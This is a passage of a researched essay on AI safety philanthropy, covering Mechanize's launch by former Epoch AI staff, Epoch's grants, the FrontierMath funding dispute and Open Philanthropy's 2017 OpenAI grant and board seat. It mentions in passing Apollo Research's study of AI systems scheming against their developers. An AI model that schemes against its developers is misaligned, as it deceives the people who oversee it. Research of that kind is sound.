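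The founders also consider technologies that governments have restricted. They accept that the United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but explain this by the availability of coal, oil and gas. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and countries kept building them despite international efforts to prevent it. They concede that human cloning is a "genuine counterexample", although its benefits would take decades to appear and it became feasible only about a generation ago. AI offers large and immediate advantages, so they expect any attempt to forgo it to fail. In their view, the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for somebody else to do it.

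*Technocalvinism*, a reply by Luke Drago, a co-founder of the startup Workshop Labs, rejects the essay's determinism and defends differential technology development, which means speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. The founders' examples don't refute this. Two inventors reaching the patent office on the same day shows that the telephone was coming, but not that societies cannot affect which of two technologies arrives first, or how well prepared they are for it.

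In the October essay, the founders also concede much of what advocates of delay want. They write that delaying or regulating a technology "may be possible" and that only forgoing it altogether seems impossible. Many people who worry about AI want such a delay so that safety research can catch up. The founders' view that people have little influence over technology is also in tension with their company's purpose. If others would automate the economy at about the same time anyway, Mechanize does little harm or good. If Mechanize does change the timing, it can bring both the cures and the dangers sooner.

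### Traitors, or researchers who never joined

Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, replied to Besiroglu's announcement, "You are a traitor." Another X user, quoted by Dyos, called the announcement "approximate confirmation that Epoch research was directly feeding into frontier capability work". Oliver Habryka's question about payment for Epoch's benchmarks reflected a similar worry.

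Elmore's accusation of disloyalty holds only if the founders owed loyalty. The other accusation is about Epoch itself, and would be true if Epoch's research had helped AI companies even before the three left. The launch is weak evidence for this second accusation. It shows that people with Epoch's skills could make something AI companies would buy, but not that those companies had been using Epoch's research.

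Epoch's defenders usually said that it had never claimed to be a safety group. They said it tried to find out what was happening in AI, took no side on what to do about it, and had never asked anyone to assume that its staff shared the safety community's fears. The founding announcement largely supports this. In it, Epoch promised evidence about when advanced AI would arrive, but did not promise to make it safer or slower.

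Epoch had nonetheless benefited from the assumption. It asked effective altruists for donations in 2023 and was still advertising jobs to them in December 2024, apparently without warning them that its staff might not share their concerns. Some critics therefore asked whether it should return unspent grant money or pass it on. But the donors had mainly paid for forecasts and data, which they got, and nobody pointed to a promise that Epoch or the founders had broken. One commenter suspected that the accusations of betrayal were really about which side the founders had taken. A researcher who left Epoch to campaign against AI companies would have used its training and reputation in much the same way, and probably nobody in the safety community would have called that a betrayal.

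If the founders came to believe that automation was good only after investors had paid them to pursue it, this would show that money influenced their opinions about AI, though in the direction opposite to the one Andreessen alleged. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that the founders had held similar views long before the company existed. Another went back to a comment Barnett had written about two years earlier and found that its forecast was much like his current one, but that its attitude to that forecast, and to what people should do about it, seemed quite different. Barnett may therefore have expected much the same future all along and become happier about it later. It is unclear when his attitude changed, so the change doesn't show that the company caused it.

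The founders' statements before the launch are a better test of the outside critics' prediction that sceptics would stay quiet until they had another income. The three were fairly open about their doubts while they still worked at Epoch, though they had investors by the time they acted on them.

Some people were less troubled because they doubted that Mechanize would matter. Startups often announce enormous ambitions and then fail, and larger companies, including Tesla and Alphabet, were already trying to automate various kinds of work. The doubt was reasonable in April 2025, when Mechanize had little more than a plan.

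### Sevilla's views

Sevilla stayed at Epoch, saying that he was not joining Mechanize and would go on serving Epoch's "public benefit mission". But the argument over the launch drew attention to his own views. In January 2025 he had already called slowing down AI development a mistake. After the launch he wrote that on balance he supported faster development so that people could benefit earlier. He was not very worried about a violent takeover by AI, but he was concerned about a few people gaining too much power and about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over the work of running society.

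He described this as a change of mind. He said he had helped start Epoch to get more evidence on AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more and as events unfolded. He said he had tried to be open about it, but he had changed his mind often and it took time to tell people about every change.

Sevilla is therefore closer than the Mechanize founders to the kind of grantee that critics of safety funders have in mind. His views diverged from the funders', but he still ran Epoch, and they would have to decide whether to support it again. The founders had acted contrary to the funders' aims and then left, so later decisions about Epoch's funding would not directly reward or punish them.

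He insisted that his opinions were not Epoch's and wrote that its staff held "a plurality of views", which he thought important for working out what would actually happen. He also tried to make Epoch's work useful to people who disagreed with him. He gave as examples *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very rapid AI progress. Both rely heavily on Epoch's research, although he does not share their outlook. This is good evidence that his views had not made the data useless to readers worried about AI. It shows less about whether a director's views affect which questions an institute studies, which an outsider would find much harder to detect.

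His reasons for wanting faster AI progress caused a separate argument. He wrote that he "selfishly" cared about himself, his friends and his family benefiting from AI, and that for some of his older relatives it might matter a great deal whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20. Several effective altruists were dismayed, because their movement asks people to give everyone's interests equal weight. Others thought this criticism was unfair, pointing out that most people care more about their relatives and that many people who fear AI are trying to protect their own children.

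Sevilla also said he would not personally accept a hypothetical 100-year delay that cut the risk of AI turning out badly for the world from 15 percent to 1 percent, since almost everyone he knew would be dead by then. He did not think anyone faced such a choice, and the 15 percent was part of the example rather than his own estimate. The delay would reduce the risk by 14 percentage points over a century, or 0.14 points a year, well below the 0.7 points at which delay starts to benefit people alive now. His refusal is therefore consistent with valuing all living people equally, as long as he gives little weight to people not yet born. Most of the disagreement is about how much those future people should count, rather than about his family.

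His position is harder to reconcile with the risks he does take seriously. Full automation is one of the clearest routes to gradual disempowerment, because workers who are no longer needed lose much of their bargaining power. Someone worried about this could still want AI sooner, for instance if he expected governments to adapt in time, but he would have reason to be wary of a company that wants to automate every job as fast as possible.

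### Google's deal

Mechanize mattered more than the doubters had expected. In April 2026 it raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. On 5 August Business Insider reported, citing four people familiar with the talks, that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) attributed Google's interest to its coding agents being weaker than Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

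Under the proposed terms, Google would have hired some of Mechanize's staff to help develop and evaluate Google's models and taken a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology, The Next Web reported. Mechanize would have remained a separate company and, according to 智东西, kept ownership of what it had built. Google has used this structure before, including in 2025 with the coding startup Windsurf, and it attracts less scrutiny from competition regulators than a takeover does. Comparing the $1.5 billion with the April valuation would be misleading, because the figure covered the whole arrangement, which could include licence fees, pay for the recruits and money for investors.

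Gonzales (2026) wrote on 25 August, in *Google's $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight*, that Google "may be considering" the deal. Business Insider reported on 11 September that it was complete. Benzinga called it a "talent deal" in the headline *Google Boosts AI Coding Armory by Completing Mechanize AI Talent Deal* (2026). The fullest account is IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's report. Its term for this translates as "talent acquisition", which may explain why some readers thought the deal was a takeover. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed that he had worked at Google DeepMind since August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers had reportedly gone there too. Mechanize had a new chief executive and was expected to continue its other business.

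Hiring is therefore the best-supported part of the completed deal. The August proposal included a licence, but the September accounts give no details of one. The price is also uncertain. IT之家 says the financial terms are now public, but the only figure it gives for the deal is the $1.5 billion from the earlier talks. It refers to Mechanize losing its founding team but does not name Barnett or Erdil among the people who moved.

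The deal weakens the argument that Mechanize was just another startup with an unrealistic plan. Its founders are still nowhere near automating the economy, but Google discussed paying more than $1.5 billion for their help and has put Besiroglu and his engineers to work on its own models. This supports the insiders' complaint that people who built their careers on safety money can end up speeding up AI. It is much harder to say how much that money contributed. Some of the experience in testing AI models that Besiroglu brought to Google came from his time at Epoch, but Mechanize's staff developed its training environments after he left Epoch, with money from investors.

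## Epoch AI's funding before and after Mechanize

Mechanize had investors, but Epoch still depended on safety philanthropy, mostly from one funder. By November 2026, Epoch had disclosed about $50 million in grants. Open Philanthropy, later renamed Coefficient Giving, had provided 96 percent of that, and no other donor had given more than about $650,000. If Open Philanthropy had cut Epoch's grants over the departures or Jaime Sevilla's support for faster AI development, Epoch would have struggled to replace the money.

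The funder gave Epoch AI more money after Mechanize launched on 17 April 2025. The table lists every grant before and after the launch that appears in Epoch AI's *Funders*, which covers donations of $70,000 or more.

| Date given by Epoch | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" |
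| March 2023 | Carl Shulman | $100,000 | General support |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $4,132,488 | General support |
| September 2024 | Sentinel Bio | $80,000 | Tracking AI models used in biology |
| January 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | General support |
| January 2025 | Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | General support |
| January 2025 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | Pilot for a new benchmark |
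| March 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $70,000 | Improving the FrontierMath benchmark |
| **Total before the launch** | | **$14,653,611** | |
| **April 2025, day not given** | Open Philanthropy | **$8,500,000** | General support |
| September 2025 | Sentinel Bio | $85,000 | Tracking AI models used in biology |
| December 2025 | Girish Sastry | $100,000 | Robotics research |
| December 2025 | Schmidt Sciences | not disclosed | Pilot for a benchmark of open mathematical problems |
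| March 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $2,740,000 | Public data center tracker |
| May 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $195,000 | General support |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $22,732,096 | General support |
| October 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $451,000 | General support |
| **Total after the launch** | | **$26,903,096** | |

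Epoch AI had added nothing more by mid-November 2026. If the $8.5 million belongs before the launch, the totals are $23.2 million before and $26.9 million after. If it belongs after, they are $14.7 million and $35.4 million. Either way, Epoch received more in the 18 months after the launch than in the nearly three years before it.

This result depends on the October 2026 grant. Without it, the total after the launch would be only $4.2 million, or $12.7 million if the disputed grant is counted. To an outsider in September 2026, Coefficient Giving's funding would have looked somewhat like reshaped funding, because its only new grants since spring 2025 were for a particular dataset and for computing.

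Epoch lists the October grant under general support. That label doesn't establish the grant's purpose, because Epoch also lists the February 2023 grant that way, while Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations* gives the 2023 grant a narrower purpose. But the October grant seems very unlikely to be for a single project, because at $22.7 million it is more than four times what the whole institute spent in 2025. It is also far too large to be an exit grant.

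### When the funder decided

Epoch dates the $4.1 million grant to April 2024, while Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* gives an award date of February 2025 and a term of two years. Both dates are before Mechanize's launch, but if Open Philanthropy first awarded this money in February 2025, the $8.5 million that Epoch reports two months later might include it.

Epoch's finances suggest that it doesn't. Epoch raised $7 million from donors and clients in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report*, and $10.3 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI (2026) in its next annual report. There are three possibilities, assuming that Epoch counts each grant in full in the year of the award:

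1. The two grants were separate and both belong to 2025. They would then add up to $12.6 million, which is more than Epoch raised from everyone that year.
2. The $8.5 million included the $4.1 million. Epoch's only listed grant for 2024 would then be $80,000 from Sentinel Bio, and nearly all of the $7 million would have to come from paid work and small donors.
3. The grants were separate and Epoch's dates are right. Its listed grants would then come to $4.2 million in 2024 and about $10 million in 2025, which fits both annual figures.

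The third is by far the most plausible. An older version of Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, from before it listed the $8.5 million, also dates the smaller grant to April 2024, so Epoch did not change the date afterwards. The funder's date may be later because Good Ventures recorded the award again for the new organization after Epoch left its fiscal sponsor, the charity Rethink Priorities, and became an independent nonprofit in early 2025, though neither Epoch nor Good Ventures has said so.

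The $8.5 million grant is harder to date, since Open Philanthropy seems to have published nothing about it, but Open Philanthropy probably did most of its deciding before Mechanize launched. It normally investigated a grant for one to three months, so even one approved on 30 April would probably have been under consideration in March. Epoch was also due for a renewal. It had asked for $6.07 million in *Epoch Impact Report 2022* to cover the two years to September 2025, and in its report on 2024 it sought up to $10 million for the next two.

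The $8.5 million is therefore very weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy reacted to Mechanize. It is slightly better evidence of the funder's attitude to scepticism, because Sevilla and several of his colleagues had already made their doubts public. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy asked for any of the money back after Mechanize launched.

Coefficient Giving made its three 2026 grants well after the launch and does not appear to have publicly explained any of them. For the early grants, it published a sentence or two. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)*, for example, describes Epoch's work on machine learning trends and on forecasting transformative AI. The closest thing to an explanation since the launch is a testimonial from Luke Muehlhauser in Epoch's report on 2025. He wrote that Coefficient Giving's strategy for AI grants depends heavily on how soon advanced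 AI will arrive, and that its staff had often used numbers from Epoch's reports when they updated their analysis. Epoch collected the testimonial for publicity, and Muehlhauser was not explaining a grant in it, but it shows that the funder was using Epoch's work months after Sevilla had made his views clear.

The increase looks less remarkable given how much the funder's own budget grew. Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants to Epoch were about 2.1 percent of the $409 million that Manifund estimates it gave to AI safety that year. Its 2026 grants to Epoch are about 2.6 percent of the $1 billion Manifund expects it to give. These shares are rough, partly because the grants may cover different numbers of years. They suggest that Epoch roughly kept its share of a fast-growing budget, with little sign that Coefficient Giving penalized or rewarded it.

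### Whether other safety donors gave again

Jaan Tallinn is not named after January 2025, but he may well have given again through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Epoch AI* traces his $600,000 to a 2024 SFF committee, and SFF gave Epoch another $646,000 in two grants in 2026. Tallinn was the funder for SFF's 2025 round, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. But by 2026 Dustin Moskovitz was paying for nearly half of the main round, whose results SFF had planned to announce in September, according to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Epoch's October grant probably came from that round, so some of it could be Moskovitz's money, which would make it less independent of Coefficient Giving's decision than it seems.

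Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, is listed only once, for a gift in 2023. Govindaiah and Aschenbrenner also appear only once. This is weak evidence that they disapproved, because individuals often make one-off gifts and Epoch does not list small ones. Shulman had also been absent from the list for the two years before the launch. Longview Philanthropy is not listed before or after the launch, so the table shows no change in its funding.

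Sentinel Bio did renew its funding, with slightly more money for the same work. Sastry and Schmidt Sciences were new donors, though both funded particular projects. The list of grants shows little sign that Mechanize damaged Epoch's standing with donors.

### Paid work for AI companies

Epoch also earns money from the companies it studies. Google DeepMind has paid it to evaluate models and commissioned a report on what AI might look like in 2030. xAI has paid for evaluations, and Anthropic for a small benchmark pilot. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, in 2026, for an audit of its data. Epoch's other clients include an investment firm, a nonprofit that studies energy, and the British government.

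Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), an essay by Sevilla, says that Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it does not subsidize its clients, and that it spends the profits mainly on public research. Epoch takes no position on whether AI progress is good, and it accepts projects that may advance AI as long as their main purpose is to improve public understanding. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares because it expects these to gain most in the situations where its work matters most. This is sensible for an institute that needs more money when AI moves fast, but it also gives Epoch a financial interest in the industry's success.

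Epoch doesn't publish what its clients pay, but its annual figures suggest that clients could not have replaced its main funder. It raised about $17.3 million in 2024 and 2025 together, and the grants in the table account for about $14.2 million of that, going by Epoch's own dates. The remaining $3 million or so covers all its paid work, small donations and the undisclosed Schmidt grant. If the outside critics are right about how funders behave, Sevilla put most of Epoch's income at risk when he said publicly that he favoured faster development.

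### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch wanted a mathematics benchmark that the best AI models could not already pass. Nat Friedman, later an investor in Mechanize, paid for a pilot, and Epoch then approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It can see all of them and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

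Epoch introduced its math benchmark, FrontierMath, in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI's support. On 20 December, OpenAI said that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2 percent of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch acknowledged the support the same day in a footnote to a revised version of its paper. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. A LessWrong post in January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, reported that many of them had not known who was paying and had expected the problems to stay with Epoch.

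Tamay Besiroglu, who was still at Epoch, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. The contract only partly explains the lack of disclosure, because Epoch later acknowledged that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It had told some of them, but not systematically.

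One worry was that o3's score might not be genuine, since OpenAI had most of the answers and had promised only verbally not to train on them. Besiroglu said the safeguard was a set of problems OpenAI had not seen. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said Epoch was still developing that set. He believed the score was genuine but could not yet vouch for it. AI companies continued to use FrontierMath and Epoch kept extending it, so the economist Paul Romer was premature in writing of its "collapse" in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*.

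The other worry, which matters more for judging safety funders, is that a company with the problems can test small experimental models on them as often as it likes and keep the design changes that raise the score. This could speed up its research even if it never trains on a single problem. It would gain much less from a benchmark that Epoch kept to itself and ran once on each finished model. Some contributors were worried about AI and might have refused to take part had they known. In another LessWrong thread, *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, one participant asked why the benchmark counted as a safety project, and another replied that Epoch had never called it one. Defenders thought that informing the public about AI's abilities was probably worth some acceleration, though nobody in these discussions could measure either effect.

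Epoch promised that for future benchmarks it would name the sponsors from the start, keep ownership and offer AI companies equal access. It continued to work for OpenAI, delivering a harder set of 50 FrontierMath problems in 2025, 20 of which it kept private.

Open Philanthropy's next grant to Epoch was $70,000 for FrontierMath in March 2025, about two months after the dispute. It funded a tournament to measure how well human mathematicians did on the problems, and tests of whether the benchmark fully captured what AI models could do, according to Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*. The grant was small, but it paid to improve a benchmark that OpenAI had commissioned and largely owned. The $8.5 million followed a month later.

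Open Philanthropy renewed Epoch's funding even though Epoch had just publicly admitted a serious failure of transparency towards its contributors. The outside critics predict that a funder punishing a change of mind will cite some other fault, and this dispute gave Open Philanthropy an excellent excuse to drop a sceptical grantee. The insiders can reasonably draw a less flattering conclusion, since Epoch had given an AI company a tool that might speed up the company's research, and Epoch's main safety funder responded with more money and no visible conditions.

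### Tolerance, or a need for data

The October 2026 grant is a clear exception to the outside critics' prediction. Sevilla had publicly supported faster AI development for 18 months while his institute relied on safety money, and Coefficient Giving then made its largest grant to Epoch so far. This may show tolerance of disagreement. The main alternative explanation is that Coefficient Giving was paying for data it needed regardless of what anyone at Epoch thought about risk.

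Good evidence supports the alternative. The funder's published grant descriptions concern trends and forecasts, and Muehlhauser's staff used Epoch's numbers to decide how to spend far larger sums. Two of the three grants in 2026 paid for a dataset and for computing. Sevilla wrote that he knew of no other organization in Epoch's niche. If he is right, a funder that disliked his opinions still could not have found another organization doing the same work. Researchers worried about AI use the data too. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, said that his team had put Epoch's index of AI capabilities into its new forecasting model.

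Epoch has also published few findings that would be unwelcome to a funder alarmed about AI. Its best-known reports mostly describe rapid progress. In one, Epoch found that companies could probably keep increasing training compute at the current rate until 2030, a roughly 10,000-fold rise. Its index showed a possible acceleration in AI capabilities from around April 2024. Even a funder that paid only for alarming results could have been happy with these. Epoch would test a funder more if it reported under its own name that AI progress was stalling, or that the chance of catastrophe was well below 1 percent, and then asked for another grant.

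But a need for data does not easily explain general support, which can also pay for Sevilla's salary and for Epoch's podcast and newsletter, where staff publish their own, sometimes speculative views. The newsletter put out 40 issues in 2025, slightly more than the number of short data analyses Epoch published. Before Mechanize launched, the newsletter had published the future founders' case for broad automation. If Coefficient Giving had been determined not to pay for such opinions, it could easily have kept buying datasets one at a time, as it did in March 2026, and left Epoch to find other money for everything else.

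The two explanations are partly compatible. Coefficient Giving probably renewed its funding because Epoch's data was useful, and tolerated the opinions of the people producing it. The renewal is evidence against the claim that safety funders support only people who are alarmed about AI. It does not show that funders ignore grantees' conclusions, because a funder might tolerate disagreement from an institute it can't replace and still refuse a sceptic whose work it doesn't need.

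Personal trust may also have helped. Tom Davidson, who worked at Open Philanthropy when he advised Epoch at its founding, was on Epoch's board by January 2026. Coefficient Giving had good reason to believe that Epoch would report its data honestly, whatever its director hoped for. A sceptic the funder's staff had never met might have found it much harder to convince them of the same.

The insiders' prediction was more accurate. The funder renewed its support, and there is no public sign that it restricted what departing staff could do with Epoch's work. Sevilla wrote that Epoch was not a company incubator, and that it "might negotiate deals" at a fair price with staff who wanted to profit from their work there. He did not say whether Mechanize had paid for anything. But another Epoch co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, went on to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organization that studies whether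 AI systems scheme against their developers. Conditions strict enough to stop Mechanize's founders from using what they had learned at Epoch could also have made it harder for Hobbhahn to use what he had learned there.

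## The 2017 grant to OpenAI and why it was not repeated

In 2017, Epoch's main funder gave OpenAI $30 million, more than it has given Epoch in any single grant. The funder also got a seat on OpenAI's board, so it was trying to influence OpenAI from the inside as well as funding it. It kept renewing Epoch's grants, but there is no public record of another grant to OpenAI.

### What Open Philanthropy wanted

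OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory, a little over a year old, that spent most of its effort on advancing AI research. When it approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in which it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years in general support. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with another board member, oversee its work on safety and governance.

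Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from how OpenAI spent the money. It wanted to be close to one of the few groups in industry that were openly trying to build transformative AI and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit that description best. Such groups could give safety researchers a good place to work and make their subject more respectable. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organization that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also doubted that anyone could plan well for events ten years away, so it preferred a close relationship with OpenAI to paying for specific research.

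Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), careful study of future policy problems, and good basic research. Open Philanthropy also thought that general support for OpenAI would probably do some good in itself, apart from securing a board seat. It was evidently willing to pay for ordinary AI research at a laboratory whose leaders it trusted.

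The two organizations had disagreed about openness. At its launch OpenAI had emphasized distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the danger, but that it might be more important to keep some breakthroughs secure, to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to the view that some breakthroughs should be kept secure, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though it expected there might be more.

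Open Philanthropy also had close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this and said that it had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging which laboratories to consider. At least two of those advisers therefore worked for the laboratory it chose. OpenAI became extremely important, which suggests that the judgment was sound, but an outsider in 2017 had good reason to want a second opinion.

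OpenAI may have been interested in Dustin Moskovitz, the funder's main donor, before the grant. In an email from OpenAI's early days, shown at a 2026 trial and reported by Courthouse News, co-founder Sam Altman listed Moskovitz among the people he imagined leading the organization. The email does not show that Moskovitz had agreed.

Open Philanthropy planned to consider renewing the grant at the end of the three years. It would ask whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. Both questions concern OpenAI's effect on risk, but Open Philanthropy also planned to check how far it agreed with OpenAI's leaders about the main risks. This is the closest its published terms come to conditioning a grant on the grantee's beliefs. The check was fairly well justified, because OpenAI's leaders would act on their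 beliefs when deciding what to build and release. It would be much harder to justify for an institute that only publishes estimates.

### What became of the seat

The Citizen's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission* (2026) recounts that OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019. Investors' profits were capped, and the nonprofit's board still governed everything. That March, Altman emailed Elon Musk, another co-founder, that investors understood they should never expect a profit. According to Courthouse News, a summary of the terms advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation."

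The idea of a for-profit predated 2019. Musk complained about the plans in a 2017 email, calling himself a "fool" for funding what he had believed was a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy did not mention the possibility when it explained its grant in March 2017, and it is unclear whether it knew.

Karnofsky was on the board when the structure changed. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which reconstructs the board's membership from archived web pages and tax filings, lists Karnofsky in both December 2018 and March 2019. There is no public account of what he said or how he voted.

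The three-year grant ended around March 2020, but Karnofsky stayed on the board until autumn 2021. He left citing a potential conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, now his wife, was helping to found Anthropic, a competitor. He had already invited Helen Toner, who had once worked for him, to replace him, according to the Financial Times' *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup*. By then she worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which began with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the encyclopedia article *Helen Toner*.

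The seat passed from Karnofsky, the funder's head, to Toner, his former colleague, well after the payments had stopped. By then, Open Philanthropy probably had no right to it. A commenter on Loeber's timeline wrote that the deal had covered only three years, so Karnofsky could suggest a successor but not impose one, and Toner could not pass the seat on. Open Philanthropy's account of the grant gives no term for the seat.

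On 17 November 2023 Toner and three other directors fired Altman, saying that he had not been candid with them. The directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, according to the Financial Times. In a podcast the following May, Toner complained that Altman had not told them about the launch, or that he owned a venture fund bearing OpenAI's name. She said he could always find an innocuous-sounding explanation, but that all four directors eventually "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

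Altman was back within five days. Investors pressed for his return, as did more than 95 percent of employees, according to Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had fired him, changed sides, and Toner had to resign. A law firm hired to investigate concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Toner thought this answered the wrong question, since a board may have good reason to dismiss a chief executive even when it is not obliged to.

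There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy had any part in the firing. Toner (2023) denied that the directors wanted to slow OpenAI down and said they acted because they could not supervise the company effectively. Safety was still part of the background. In recorded testimony for the 2026 trial, she said it had received less priority once OpenAI had a for-profit side, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*.

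Loeber, writing the day after the firing, was nevertheless troubled by the funder's connections. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy had largely funded, and he thought this made them too likely to vote together. In *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the investor Vinod Khosla went further and blamed the episode on misplaced concern about existential risk. His firm had invested in OpenAI, so he stood to lose if Altman stayed away.

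The seat's power was limited largely because it carried only one vote. At the end of 2017, Karnofsky sat on a board that Loeber counts as six people. By early 2023 there were nine directors, but three left that year without being replaced, and Loeber thinks even one of them might have prevented Altman's firing. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* comments on a New York Times report that the remaining directors had been quarrelling for over a year, partly about whom to appoint. A lone director with a funder's concerns could ask questions, but needed allies to do more. Even a majority's main power was to dismiss the chief executive, and that failed once the staff and investors refused to accept it.

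The benefits of a board seat are also hard to verify. Toner still owes OpenAI a duty of confidentiality. One person recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the seat had led to good changes, which she could not describe because of a nondisclosure agreement. This may be true, but outsiders cannot check it. Directors also have reasons not to criticize the company in public. A participant in the *Sam Altman Open AI Discussion Thread* complained that effective altruists had given Altman money and credibility without good grounds for trusting him, and had then mostly avoided criticizing him. The same person noted that Toner had apologized to Altman for mild criticism in an academic paper.

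### Why there was no second grant

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have said why it did not renew the grant, or whether it considered doing so. It had promised an in-depth review at the end of the term, but in November 2025 its page about the grant still contained nothing on the outcome. The main possibilities are that OpenAI no longer needed the money, that Karnofsky had a conflict of interest over Anthropic, and that Open Philanthropy disapproved of OpenAI's course.

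OpenAI's finances had changed. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman testified in 2026 that becoming a for-profit was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that the founders had decided years earlier that they needed a for-profit company to attract talent and compete. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, so another $10 million a year would have made little difference.

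However, Open Philanthropy had never justified the grant mainly by OpenAI's need for money, and it had noted in 2017 that OpenAI had other substantial sources of income. It wanted the partnership, which it still had in early 2020 because Karnofsky was still on the board. A second $30 million would have bought very little more, so Open Philanthropy could have decided not to repeat the grant without anyone there changing their opinion of OpenAI.

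The founding of Anthropic explains why Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, but it is a poor explanation for why the grant was not renewed in 2020, because Anthropic was founded after the grant had ended. Open Philanthropy already had a conflict of interest in 2020, since Daniela Amodei, the partner of its director, Karnofsky, had joined OpenAI by 2018. Renewing the grant would have meant recommending money for her employer. Karnofsky later disclosed that she held shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. But her brother already worked at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy made the first grant, and it had apparently considered disclosure sufficient.

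Open Philanthropy's standards for conflicts of interest may have become stricter. When Karnofsky left the organization, he wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that people were confused about his role in its funding decisions, which was a particular problem when his wife was president of a major AI company. After 2021, this conflict could have affected any decision about OpenAI, because a new grant would have helped his wife's competitor and a refusal could have looked like an attempt to harm it.

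The evidence for disapproval is mostly circumstantial. According to the New York Times report that Willison quotes, the scientist who left to form Anthropic had first gone to OpenAI's board with other researchers to try to push Altman out. If people so close to Karnofsky had lost confidence in Altman, Karnofsky may have had doubts too. But the report dates the attempt to 2021, after the grant had ended, and does not give Karnofsky's view.

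Other evidence suggests approval. Karnofsky remained on the board and helped find a sympathetic successor, but this is only weak evidence, because a funder worried about OpenAI would have had even more reason to keep a director there. His interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, recorded before the board fired Altman, is more useful. Karnofsky said he did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force, though he called the question "highly debatable". He thought it had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would otherwise have taken its place.

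This is a fairly qualified defence. Open Philanthropy's test for renewal was whether OpenAI was a "significant positive force" for reducing risk, and someone could agree with everything Karnofsky told Patel and still think it was not. Karnofsky might therefore have decided against renewal without thinking that OpenAI had betrayed anyone.

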